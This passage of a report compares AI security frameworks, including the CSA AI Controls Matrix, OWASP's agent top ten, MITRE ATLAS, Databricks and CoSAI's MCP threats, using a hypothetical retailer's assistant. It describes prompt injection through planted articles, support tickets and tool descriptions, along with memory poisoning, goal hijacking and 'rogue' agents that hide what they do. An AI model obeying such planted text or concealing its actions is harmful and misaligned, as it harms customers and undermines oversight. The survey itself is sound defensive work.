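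The business continuity domain of the matrix covers the event in detail, whatever the cause. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for:

- an analysis of what happens to the business if an AI service that it depends on fails (BCR-02);
- a continuity plan that includes the model being unable to answer (BCR-04);
- an exercise, at least once a year, that tests how the application copes with a failed AI service (BCR-06);
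- a way to get accurate news from the supplier and pass it on to customers (BCR-07);
- a reduced service that the company can run in the meantime (BCR-09).

For the retailer, a reduced service might mean a keyword search of the help articles, with staff answering questions about orders. Switching to another supplier's model would preserve more of the service, but the replacement might respond differently to a planted article, so the retailer would need to test it before an outage.

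SP 800-53 offers much the same protection in general terms. CP-02 requires a contingency plan, and SA-09 requires an organisation to set security requirements for outside services and monitor whether suppliers meet them. Neither control needs to mention AI, because losing a hosted model for a day is similar to losing a payment service.

### Who is responsible for what

In Google's terms, the retailer is a model consumer for the hosted language model and a model creator for the classifier. In the matrix, it is an application provider and an AI customer, like the company with the staff chatbot. It is also roughly a model provider for the classifier, although the Cloud Security Alliance defines that role in terms of companies that distribute models for others to build on.

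A reasonable division of the work would be:

| Event | Retailer | Supplier of the hosted model | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted article | Review sellers' articles; limit each search to the customer's own orders; filter and test the assistant | Make the model resist hidden instructions; document known weaknesses | Provide access controls that the retailer can apply to the index |
| Copied classifier | Close the account; limit access to the weights; watch for unusual downloads | Nothing, since it has no part in the classifier | Make sure access controls and logs work |
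| Day's outage | Plan and practise a reduced service; inform customers | Restore the service; report progress | Restore its own machines if the failure started there |

The frameworks differ in how much detail they give about who is responsible. Google assigns responsibility for prompt injection, and for all three controls against it, to both model creators and model consumers. The retailer and its supplier can see that they share responsibility, but the entry does not specify what each should do.

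The Cloud Security Alliance keeps the same control for everybody but changes what an auditor checks. For input validation, its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover the model's own defences, including those against manipulated text, images and program code. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* have the auditor check whether the customer's defences suit its use of the model. The supplier could therefore pass with a robust general model while the retailer failed because nobody had considered articles from outside sellers.

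The customer guidelines also cover the relationship between the two companies. Auditors check whether contracts require suppliers to develop software securely, and whether the customer reviews changes such as a new model version and has a fallback. For the retailer, these checks are relevant to both the planted article and the outage, since a supplier's update could weaken the model's resistance to hidden instructions or stop the assistant from working.

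### Engineers, auditors and testers

The SAIF map is a good starting point for an engineer designing the assistant because it is short and follows the parts of the system. But it would not lead the engineer to plan for an outage, and they would have to notice the missing check on the search on their own.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guide for auditors has some of the most practical engineering advice on planted instructions. Under AIS-15, an application should assemble the whole prompt on the server, where users can't alter it. It should also store its standing instructions separately and mark where a user's text begins and ends. Retrieved articles need the same treatment as users' text. Engineers can build these features before an auditor asks for them.

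An auditor needs something to verify, and an instruction to minimise access doesn't define how much access is too much. The matrix is more useful because it lets the auditor ask for particular records. For AIS-15, the auditor interviews the people responsible, obtains a complete list of the application's AI features, inspects a sample and evaluates the results. The auditor also needs to check the list against marketing material, release notes and the code, in case the company forgot to include an assistant. For the contractor's account, the auditor can simply compare the names of people who have left with the accounts that are still open.

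SP 800-53 also suits an auditor, particularly in an organisation that already uses it. But an auditor working from the general catalogue has to know enough about AI to include the search index and the stored weights in the sample.

Testers get more from OWASP's top ten or ATLAS. To test for the planted article, a tester could add a harmless document with hidden instructions and then ask the assistant an ordinary question. They should do this while logged in as a customer. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluation tools, describes a test of whether an application reveals sensitive data to callers who have not logged in. The retailer's assistant could pass that test and still show one customer's order to another.

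An attack list is less useful for the other two events. An ordinary penetration test might find the old account, but comparing personnel and account records is cheaper and more reliable. To prepare for the outage, staff need to rehearse it by switching off the connection to the model and seeing what happens. The business continuity manager would normally organise that rehearsal, and a tester working from the list would have no reason to suggest it.

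### Buyers and STAR for AI

A buyer usually can't inspect a supplier's systems and has to rely on documents. A discipline-based catalogue helps because the supplier can send each question to the staff who know the answer. *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) advises companies to base their supplier questionnaires on the matrix and write its requirements into contracts, including rights to audit and duties to report incidents.

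The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is ready-made for this purpose. It lists the controls, with questions about each, and has a section where the supplier justifies its answers and gives evidence. A typical question is whether the supplier reviews its audit policies every year.

The questionnaire has 320 questions for 247 control objectives. If every objective has at least one question, at least 174 have only one. A single question can establish that a supplier has a continuity plan, but not much about how well the plan works. The retailer would still need to ask how long past outages lasted, what the supplier promises in its contract, and whether customers receive notice before a model changes.

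The completed questionnaire is the basis of STAR for AI, the Alliance's certification programme. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, companies that meet the requirements appear in a public registry, where buyers can look them up. There are two levels, and a company at the first level can add an automated check:

| Level | What the company provides | Who or what checks it |
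|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A completed questionnaire | No outside auditor |
| Level 1 with a Valid-AI-ted badge | A completed questionnaire | Automated scoring |
| Level 2 | A questionnaire that has gone through automated scoring, plus outside certification or a report | Automated scoring, with outside auditors for the certification or report |

For Level 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* accepts certification under ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security), ISO/IEC 42001 (a similar standard for managing AI), or both. A company can instead use a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. Companies can therefore build on audits they already pay for, but two suppliers with the same level may have had quite different audits.

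Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*, calls the automated scoring an "AI-assisted quality check" for self-assessments. Such a tool can flag a vague or incomplete answer, but reading the retailer's answers would not uncover a contractor's open account if the retailer didn't know about it.

Level 2 was also less demanding at its launch than the Alliance had suggested. In August 2025, Catteddu described an assessment of every control in the matrix, with visits, interviews and technical tests of AI security. The initial version followed in November. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, it combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a completed questionnaire and automated scoring. An outside body certified how the company managed AI, but the company itself supplied the detailed answers about the matrix.

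The Cloud Security Alliance has since widened the programme, and its *Submission Guide* (2026), released in October, covers certificates under either ISO standard or both. Buyers should still ask which controls an auditor tested, on which systems and when. They should also check which version of the questionnaire a company used, since the first Level 2 companies used version 1.0.2.

Even a thorough audit of the supplier would answer only some of the retailer's questions. It could show that the supplier tests its model against prompt injection and rehearses for outages, but not whether the retailer's search returns the right orders or whether the retailer closes old accounts. The retailer can use the same questionnaire to examine its own work, but it needs to answer separately for the assistant and the classifier, because a good answer for one may be false for the other.

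There is little evidence of how people use these frameworks in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to reach Level 2, which shows that two large suppliers considered it worth having. Schellman's *From Cloud Security to AI Assurance* (2025) recommends the matrix for finding gaps, preparing audit checklists and running mock audits. Schellman is an audit firm that offers help with ISO/IEC 42001, so it has an interest in that advice, and it doesn't report results from clients who followed it. No published study appears to have given engineers, auditors, testers or buyers the same system with different frameworks and compared what they found.

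## Does the arrangement change which risks and controls a framework covers?

Regrouping a finished list of risks or controls doesn't add or remove any entries, so the arrangement can affect coverage only while the publisher is still deciding what to write. A publisher drafting under the names of attacks might never think of a supplier's power failure, but would be more likely to if there were a business continuity heading to fill. This effect is plausible but probably modest. Published comparisons find large differences in coverage, but most come from what each publisher set out to include. The people who made the comparisons also often had their own framework to promote.

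### Controls left to other standards

The Cloud Security Alliance has compared its AI Controls Matrix with five sets of requirements or guidance. For each of the matrix's 247 controls, it recorded no gap, a partial gap or a full gap in the other document. Bregkou, an analyst at the Alliance, reports these totals:

| Compared with the matrix | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
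| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

AIC4, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), is a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. The last row combines NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide to managing AI risk, with its profile for generative AI.

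AIC4 comes closest to the matrix. Both extend older sets of cloud security controls to AI, so they would share many controls however their publishers had grouped them. The NIST documents come last because they contain little about data centres, encryption keys or business continuity. NIST covers those subjects in SP 800-53, which the Alliance did not include in this comparison, so the figure of 18 partly reflects how NIST divides its advice between publications.

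AIUC-1 shows how much such a division can matter. It is a certification for AI agents that covers security, safety and reliability, and it is meant to sit beside a company's general security programme. It leaves ordinary IT and cloud security to ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and a privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701. According to Bregkou, 97 of its 104 full gaps are controls that it deliberately leaves to those other standards, on matters such as buildings, personnel, laptops and continuity. Without them, the sum changes:

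- Controls still in the comparison: 247 − 97 = 150
- Full gaps that remain: 104 − 97 = 7
- Share of full gaps: 7 ÷ 150, or about 5% instead of 42%

The share of controls with no gap rises from 28% to 47%. But 73 of the 150 controls on this narrower list still have partial gaps, so AIUC-1 is far from a complete match. The subtraction also slightly favours AIUC-1, because it removes general security controls only where AIUC-1 does not cover them. A stricter calculation would also remove any that AIUC-1 covers fully or in part.

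Which percentage is more useful depends on the certificates a supplier holds. Suppose the retailer from the earlier example is choosing a supplier of AI agents. If the supplier has AIUC-1 and a sound ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the 5% is more relevant to the retailer. If it has only AIUC-1, the retailer should start from the 42% and ask, for example, how the supplier removes a departing contractor's access.

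Bregkou makes the same allowance when rating how well each document aligns with the matrix. AIUC-1 gets four stars out of five, the same as ISO/IEC 42001, although AIUC-1 has fewer than half as many controls with no gap. That is reasonable, but NIST's documents get only two stars, even though Bregkou says they too intentionally leave infrastructure to other publications. The stars therefore seem less reliable than the counts.

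The comparison also only looks for the matrix's controls in other documents, so it cannot reveal anything that the matrix lacks. If a standard had 50 requirements that each matched a different control in the matrix, it would cover only 20% of the matrix's 247 controls, even though the matrix would cover the whole standard. A comparison that started from the EU AI Act's duties on transparency and human oversight could give very different results from those in the table. The Alliance has an interest in starting from the matrix, since it offers certification based on the matrix and presents the gaps in other documents as ones that the matrix can fill.

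### Familiar security and new assets

The AIUC-1 figures suggest that a large part of any AI control catalogue is ordinary security. OWASP's AI Exchange offers another way to estimate this, because its entries note whether international standards already contain each control. OWASP's *Input threats* covers attacks that someone carries out by sending inputs to a model. Its general controls against such attacks, and its specific ones against evasion, number 11:

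| What OWASP says about existing standards | Controls |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27002 covers it fully | Monitoring use of the model; controlling access to it |
| ISO/IEC 27002 has no such control | Limiting how often people can query the model |
| An ISO/IEC report covers general robustness, but not attacks explicitly | Choosing a model design that resists evasion |
| No ISO/IEC standard covers it yet | Handling abnormal inputs; spotting suspicious series of inputs; hiding confidence scores; detecting evasion attempts; training on misleading examples; distorting inputs; training a second model on the first one's softened outputs |

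Only two of the 11 are fully covered. Evasion exploits patterns that a model has learned rather than ordinary software faults, so a small overlap with a general security catalogue is unsurprising. Existing encryption and access controls should provide much more of the protection needed for stored training data or model files.

Even "fully" needs some interpretation. OWASP notes that the ISO/IEC 27002 controls on logging and monitoring contain no detail on the patterns that attacks on AI produce. The retailer's security team may already log every request to its refund classifier, but to recognise an attack, it also has to know that hundreds of nearly identical requests could mean somebody is searching for a version the classifier will approve.

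Website operators already limit queries to keep a service running under heavy traffic, while OWASP recommends query limits mainly to slow down attackers who learn by trial and error. If an attack needs 10,000 queries and the system accepts one a minute, the attack will take about a week, which gives defenders time to notice. The limit does nothing against an attack that works on the first try, as one that uses a planted help article might.

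The same framework can do well in one comparison and badly in another, partly because the comparisons use different lists. A general security catalogue will match many entries in a list that includes personnel and buildings but few in a list about misleading inputs, even though its arrangement is the same in both cases.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

The broadest comparison of threats concerns systems in which several AI agents work together. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats. They wrote it for Crew Scaler, an organisation then applying for charitable status, in response to a NIST request for information.

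Nguyen and colleagues first assembled a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters, then used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 candidate threats from it. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems reviewed the candidates, and the team grouped the results into 193 main items in nine categories. One group of items concerns people who have to approve so many agent actions that they stop reading them. The items are plausible attacks rather than recorded events, and a survey of the evidence for each threat was still under way when the paper appeared.

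Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on every item. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and a 3 means a direct and specific remedy. Nguyen and colleagues count an item as covered if it scores at least 2. They don't say who assigned the scores, how many scorers there were or how often they agreed. This matters because the main results depend on the line between minimal and indirect guidance, which is hard to draw.

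The weakest category was non-determinism, the tendency of AI systems to respond differently to the same request, with an average score of 1.23 across the 16 frameworks. Data leakage followed at 1.34 and the exploitation of trust between agents at 1.37. The highest average was only 1.58, for memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what agents store for later use.

Five items scored 1 in every framework. Three concern specialised planning methods, and one concerns exploiting limits on computing resources. The fifth is a catch-all entry for "other" risks of exploited trust, which no publisher could be expected to address specifically.

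The abstract's claim that no framework covers a majority of any category cannot be right. OWASP's work on agents averages 2.16 on identity and provenance. An average above 2 on this scale requires more 3s than 1s, so more than half the items in that category must have scored at least 2.

How Nguyen and colleagues built the list also affected the scores. They told the AI model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented in NIST's AI RMF and attack catalogue. This was a sensible way to find new threats, but it left out many of the threats on which NIST would have scored best. NIST's score is therefore a poor measure of how well it covers AI security in general.

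The size of the categories has a similar effect. Non-determinism, data leakage and exploited trust have 34 items each, together more than half the total, while injection has seven. Even excellent advice on prompt injection can therefore add less than 4% of the total to a framework's score. If Nguyen and colleagues had divided injection as finely as data leakage, the same frameworks would have received different percentages, however they arrange their own risks and controls.

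### Sorting the frameworks by arrangement

The 12 frameworks below are those for which Nguyen and colleagues give a percentage or a count of items. Several of the percentages are their counts divided by 193. For the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, they mention only 174 threats, and dividing by 174 would give 15.5% instead of 14.0%.

| Framework | Main arrangement | Scored 2 or 3 | Scored 3 |
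|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Mostly by attack or risk | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon employees | By threat, with a separate list of controls | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| Generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office | By life-cycle stage | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| MITRE ATLAS | By attack | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | By layer: general IT, AI, industry | 50.8% | 1.0% |
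| NIST AI RMF, with the catalogue of attacks | By management function, and by attack | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Google's guide to secure agents | By principle | 44.0% | Not given |
| Accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | By principle | 40.9% | 0% |
| Cisco A2A Scanner | By threats to one protocol | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Responsible AI strategy from the US Defense Department | By broad policy aim | 14.0% | 0% |
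| AI data security guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partners | By practice, for data only | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| Responsible AI guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit | By life-cycle stage | 6.2% | 0% |

Three of the top four frameworks start from attacks or threats, but that may not be why they cover the most. Comparing frameworks against a list of threats naturally favours other lists of threats, and OWASP and the Amazon employees wrote specifically about agents. The A2A Scanner also starts from threats and deals with agents, but it covers only 28 items because it is limited to one protocol that agents use to communicate.

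The two life-cycle frameworks are the most useful comparison because they are arranged similarly but differ greatly in technical detail. Both come from the US Defense Department and apply the same five ethical principles, but one covers ten times as many items as the other. The AI office's toolkit calls for defences against prompt injection, tests with simulated attacks and continuous monitoring, and lists about 100 tools. The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines consist mainly of worksheets with questions about who is responsible and how people will check the system.

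Only one framework in the study is clearly arranged by security discipline, which is too few to judge how such frameworks perform in general. It is a Defense Department guide that applies a general control catalogue to AI, and Nguyen and colleagues place it in the lowest group. They found it strong on infrastructure, but its threats came from older attacks on machine learning and left out many of the risks of agents. The study did not include the AI Controls Matrix, SP 800-53 itself, Google's SAIF map, the Databricks framework or OWASP's AI Exchange. It therefore offers almost no evidence on whether frameworks arranged by component cover more than those arranged by discipline.

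The ranking changes again in the last column, which counts only direct remedies and is more useful to an engineer looking for something to build. The GAO's framework covers 79 items by the headline measure, close to Google's guide to securing agents, because its general requirements for supervision and monitoring have some bearing on many threats. It contains no specific technical controls, so its count in the last column is zero. ATLAS moves from fourth place to second among the frameworks with a known figure.

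### Comparisons by framework publishers

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* compares Cisco's framework with ATLAS, NIST's catalogue of attacks, OWASP's lists and AI companies' guidelines, which are grouped in a single column. The comparison has seven dimensions: content safety, AI security, the life cycle, multiple agents and tools, multiple kinds of media, the supply chain, and how well a framework unites these subjects. Cisco rates its own framework "Yes" on all seven. ATLAS, NIST and OWASP get one "Yes" each, and the AI companies' guidelines get none.

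Cisco explains its view of the other frameworks in an appendix, but gives no rule for separating "Yes" from "Partial". Five of the seven dimensions closely match Cisco's own design aims, so its high score is unsurprising. The table is useful for showing what Cisco wanted to add, but it is a weak comparison of quality, particularly because one column combines OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, which publish quite different kinds of guidance.

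The table also offers little evidence that arrangement determines coverage. Cisco's framework and MITRE's ATLAS are both arranged by attack, yet their ratings are almost opposite. They differ mainly in scope. Cisco's framework includes harmful content, for example, while ATLAS concentrates on attacks against AI systems.

The Cisco table conflicts with the 193-threat study on one point. Cisco rates ATLAS "No" for multiple agents and tools, but Nguyen and colleagues found it the best of their 16 frameworks on exploited trust between agents, with an average score of 2.09. They scored a release from spring 2025 and Cisco published its table that December, so Cisco cannot have been judging a less developed ATLAS. Either the two assessments measured different things, or they used different standards for what counts as coverage.

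The 133 real incidents that Huwyler fitted into the taxonomy came from reports in the public AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Of these, 81 went under misuse, 36 under unreliable outputs, seven under the supply chain and nine under the other six domains. Huwyler did not try to place the same incidents in ATLAS, OWASP's lists or any other framework, so the result can't show that the taxonomy covers more of them than those frameworks do.

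Huwyler's counts allow a rough estimate of how much a catalogue limited to attacks would miss. Whatever headings it used, it would leave out the 36 cases (27% of the total) in the domain of unreliable outputs, which covers errors that happen without outside manipulation. It might also miss many of the misuse cases, because that domain includes deepfakes and disinformation. A fraudster who makes a fake video is using an AI system to harm someone else, which many publishers of AI security frameworks would consider outside their subject.

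An incident database has its own biases. Huwyler suggests that the counts for bias and for drift, the gradual loss of a model's accuracy, are low because companies don't disclose these failures. The retailer might well keep the theft of its classifier quiet too. Huwyler's paper is also inconsistent about which failures are most common. Its methods section lists unreliable outputs and biases, but misuse is far ahead in its results. Huwyler both designed the taxonomy and classified the cases, so an independent test with several frameworks would be stronger evidence.

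### Staff who use AI without approval

A comparison from the public sector found a gap that all its frameworks share. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, identified ten ways in which the adoption of AI can undermine cybersecurity in government. They checked five frameworks against each one: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its AI RMF, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and COBIT, a guide to governing IT. "Full" means that a framework has explicit controls or assigns responsibility, and "partial" means general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially. The table counts how many of the five received each rating:

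| Cause of failure | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use AI tools without approval | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Security staff receive too many alerts to check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Staff adopt AI faster than rules can change | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Security teams are too small for the workload | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Nobody can explain an AI system's decisions | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| No unit is responsible for staff use of AI | 0 | 5 | 0 |
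| Staff know too little about AI | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Purchasing rules ignore AI | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Data goes to foreign services | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Suppliers expose the organisation to attack | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Unapproved use of AI is often called shadow AI. For example, a benefits officer might paste a claimant's letter into a public chatbot to get a summary, sending the letter outside the department without the security team knowing. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms.

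The five frameworks are arranged in several different ways, so a gap they share is hard to attribute to any one arrangement. The gap probably arises because their publishers start with systems that an organisation knows it has. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that consumer AI tools don't appear on standard asset registers and that ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that provide or operate AI systems. A component-based framework would also miss the public chatbot if it wasn't on the department's system diagram. Huwyler, by contrast, lists "Shadow AI Usage" as a kind of misuse, so a publisher who thinks of the problem can easily find a place for it.

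However, the rating of "none" may be too harsh. Salahuddin and colleagues gave all five frameworks a "partial" for unclear responsibility because each says something general about accountability. By the same standard, a general rule on the acceptable use of information could earn a "partial" for unapproved AI. They also credit the AI RMF with an "Explain function", although they themselves list its only four functions as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

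They describe their ratings as analytical judgements and say that interviews and case studies should follow. They declare no competing interests, but they plan to develop a new maturity model, a tool for assessing how well an organisation manages AI security, and gaps in existing frameworks strengthen the case for it. The main finding is still useful because a department can check it by asking whether any of its security rules specify which chatbots the benefits officer may use.

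### Scope, age and intended reader

Scope explains more of these differences than any other factor. Nearly all of AIUC-1's full gaps fall outside its scope, and guidance that covers only one protocol or only data scores low for the same reason. Scope is also why a taxonomy that includes deepfakes and honest mistakes can classify more incidents than a catalogue of attacks.

A framework's age also affects its coverage, but less consistently. ENISA published its framework in June 2023, before agents were common, and Nguyen and colleagues found no guidance in it on prompt injection or trust between agents. Yet it covers 98 of their 193 items, while the NSA's May 2025 guidance covers only 19. ENISA's framework is about securing AI systems as a whole and the NSA's guidance is about protecting data, so a recent date helps only if the publisher was trying to cover the new threats.

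Scores also go out of date. MITRE has expanded ATLAS considerably since the spring 2025 release that Nguyen and colleagues scored, so anyone choosing a framework now should check the current release before relying on the 52.8%.

The intended reader mostly affects the depth of a framework's coverage. The GAO wrote for auditors and agency managers, who need to ask whether somebody monitors a system and who is accountable for it. Those questions give the GAO's framework broad coverage of threats but no direct remedies for them. OWASP's material on agents, written largely for developers and operators, has the highest share of direct remedies. A manager could still find the GAO's questions more useful, so the lack of direct remedies doesn't make the GAO's framework worse for its purpose.

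Arrangement may still have some effect on coverage. These comparisons cannot rule it out, because publishers choose their scope and headings together. MITRE, for example, set out to describe attackers, so it had reason to use attacks as headings and little reason to write about power failures. Separating the two choices would take an experiment in which several teams received the same brief, readers and time but different headings. The effect is probably limited, since Google and Databricks both started with the parts of a system and still covered incident response.

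## Where do AI agents fit in these arrangements?

Agents became common after many publishers had chosen their headings, so they are a good test of how each arrangement handles something new. Suppose the retailer turns its support assistant into an agent that can issue refunds and change delivery addresses, remembers past conversations, and asks a courier company's agent to trace parcels. The assistant works in a loop, which Databricks describes as breaking a request into steps, choosing a tool, looking at the result and deciding what to do next.

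The change gives the retailer four more things to secure. With tools, the agent can act on a wrong answer. With memory, one bad message can affect conversations weeks later. Messages from other agents bring in text that nobody at the retailer wrote. Finally, the retailer delegates permissions to the agent that are wider than any customer's, because the agent serves all of them. A customer who gets it to open somebody else's order is using the agent's permissions instead of their own. Security specialists call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

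Databricks considers the risk of such borrowed access minimal in ordinary retrieval systems, unlike in agents. The salary leak suggests that this underestimates the risk in retrieval, since the staff chatbot had no tools and still showed an employee a letter that the employee had no right to see. Agents make this existing fault worse because they search for data through many more routes.

### A thirteenth component

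Databricks responded in March 2026 by adding agents to its 12 components as a thirteenth, with three parts:

| Part | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent core | 15 | Memory poisoning; tool misuse; overwhelming the people who approve actions |
| Tools: MCP server | 10 | Tool poisoning; excessive permissions; supply chain attacks |
| Tools: MCP client | 10 | Connecting to a malicious server; insecure storage of credentials |

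The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the AI application connects to it. The extension added six controls and brought the framework's total to 97 risks and 73 controls.

A new component is easy to add because the older entries can stay where they are, and engineers who don't use agents can skip it. Databricks lists the agent core as a component, but most of its 15 entries are attacks, such as identity spoofing and communication poisoning. The company has in effect put a short attack catalogue inside a component list. In its announcement, *Agentic AI Security*, Databricks acknowledges drawing heavily on MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's work, among others.

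The other two parts depend on a single protocol. Databricks notes that competing ways to connect agents are still developing, and a company that used one of them would have to translate 20 of the 35 entries. Splitting the connection into two ends also produces near-duplicates. Excessive permissions appear under both the server, which requests too many, and the client, which grants too many. Insecure communication also appears under both.

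### Two answers from OWASP

The threat grid in OWASP's AI Exchange has no separate section for agents. OWASP describes its overview of agents as a set of attention points, "not a separate threat landscape", and tells readers to look instead at a system's properties, such as whether the model can trigger actions, whether untrusted data comes in and whether data can go out. By this standard, a camera that opens a door is mildly agentic, and a group of agents that plan and act in a loop without people is very agentic.

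This approach works because the grid already separates how an attacker gets in from the harm that follows. When an attacker diverts an agent from its task, OWASP classes the diversion, called goal hijacking, as an impact, and whatever caused it, such as prompt injection, as the threat. Likewise, OWASP treats deceptive plans as a common result of injection or altered memory, not as a separate class of attack. It groups memory with retrieved passages as augmentation data.

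AI agents fit these arrangements imperfectly. OWASP names one threat that exists only where agents exchange messages, which is manipulation of a message's structure and can include forging the sender's identity. But it also warns that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to an agent with many tools. The data-flow diagram that OWASP recommends elsewhere will therefore be less complete for an agent than for a question-answering chatbot.

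OWASP's GenAI Security Project made the opposite choice and published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper. The entries are:

| Code | Entry | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden prompts turn an assistant to an attacker's purpose |
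| ASI02 | Tool misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent exceed its intended scope |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Somebody poisons a component that the agent loads while running |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information changes behaviour long afterwards |
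| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive explanation wins approval for a harmful action |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent conceals what it does or acts on its own initiative |

Goal hijacking is the first entry in the list of ten, whereas the AI Exchange treats it as an impact. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the two projects have different purposes. A developer with only an hour will learn more about agents from ten vivid headings than from the AI Exchange's grid. An analyst counting incidents will do better with the AI Exchange, because one incident can fit several of the ten headings.

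Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks "are not theoretical" and name an incident for six of the ten. Their announcement names none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust, so it is probably weaker evidence that these four have already caused harm, though they may be just as important as warnings.

Separate lists also give people more to read. The 2026 edition of the language model top ten still includes excessive agency, and both lists cover supply chains and poisoning. By March 2026, OWASP (2026) was promoting a guide to building secure MCP servers as well. The retailer's developers would need parts of both lists and the guide.

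### Disciplines and life-cycle stages

NIST's planned overlays rearrange the least, because they keep the same control families. NIST has proposed one use case for single agents and another for several agents working together. The two descriptions are almost identical, except that the second adds cooperation and coordination. NIST has not released a draft for either, so nobody can yet compare its controls for agents with those of Databricks or OWASP.

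Agents fit well into identity management and logging, because those teams already know how to manage accounts, permissions and histories of actions. Delegation is harder. Over a day, the retailer's agent legitimately needs access to every customer's orders, so a permanent account with only the access it needs would still be very powerful. It is safer to give the agent one customer's permissions for one conversation. Least privilege has always allowed for this, but a team that reviews accounts once a year might not think of it.

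An agent's memory is hard to place in frameworks organised by life-cycle stage. These frameworks usually list data poisoning under development, when people collect and clean the data. But an agent writes to its memory while customers are using the agent, and OWASP compares this memory to a source of training data. An agent could therefore be poisoned once in use, even if its team completed every data check before launch. ETSI's life cycle at least includes monitoring in its maintenance phase.

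### Twelve categories for one protocol

CoSAI went further than Databricks and wrote a whole framework for the connection between agents and tools. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) advertises "almost forty" threats, although the numbered list has 34. The paper divides them among 12 categories. The last column below counts the threats that CoSAI considers specific to the protocol:

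| Category | Subject | Protocol-specific threats |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Authentication and identity | 1 |
| T2 | Access control | 0 |
| T3 | Checking and cleaning inputs | 0 |
| T4 | Separating data from instructions | 3 |
| T5 | Data protection and confidentiality | 0 |
| T6 | Integrity and verification | 3 |
| T7 | Sessions and transport | 0 |
| T8 | Network isolation | 1 |
| T9 | Trust boundaries and privilege design | 1 |
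| T10 | Resource limits | 0 |
| T11 | Supply chain and life cycle | 1 |
| T12 | Logging and monitoring | 0 |

Most of these headings would fit in a general security catalogue, so CoSAI has nested one arrangement inside another, using security disciplines to organise the threats to a single component. This is useful because a protocol is small enough for one engineer to understand but involves many kinds of work. The network team can read T7 and T8, and whoever approves new software can read T11.

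Even with nesting, some items fit several categories. CoSAI's table lists its 34 threats in 44 places. "Shadow" servers, which staff or attackers set up without the organisation's knowledge, appear under integrity, network isolation and supply chain. Because of such repeats, the last column adds up to ten, although only seven different threats are specific to the protocol.

CoSAI also labels every threat by how new it is, which works as a facet. Besides the seven threats specific to MCP, eight are known threats that take a different form with MCP, and 19 are conventional. The new ones are concentrated in T4 and T6. In tool poisoning, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Ordinary software would ignore the description, but a model reads it to decide when to use the tool.

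These labels are hard to reconcile with CoSAI's argument that MCP needs a "fundamentally different threat model". CoSAI reasons that other frameworks assume components follow predefined logic, whereas in MCP a language model makes decisions that affect security. That is true of T4. But CoSAI itself counts more than half of the threats as conventional, and some of the incidents it cites also involved conventional faults. In May 2025, for example, weak separation between customers of the work-management company Asana exposed data across as many as 1,000 organisations. The argument better fits another case, in which researchers showed that instructions in a support ticket could make a coding assistant reveal private database tables, though the assistant also had more access than it needed.

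To compare the different responses, suppose a customer tells the retailer's agent that the company has agreed to refund all the customer's orders without requiring returns. The agent saves this as a fact and acts on it the following week.

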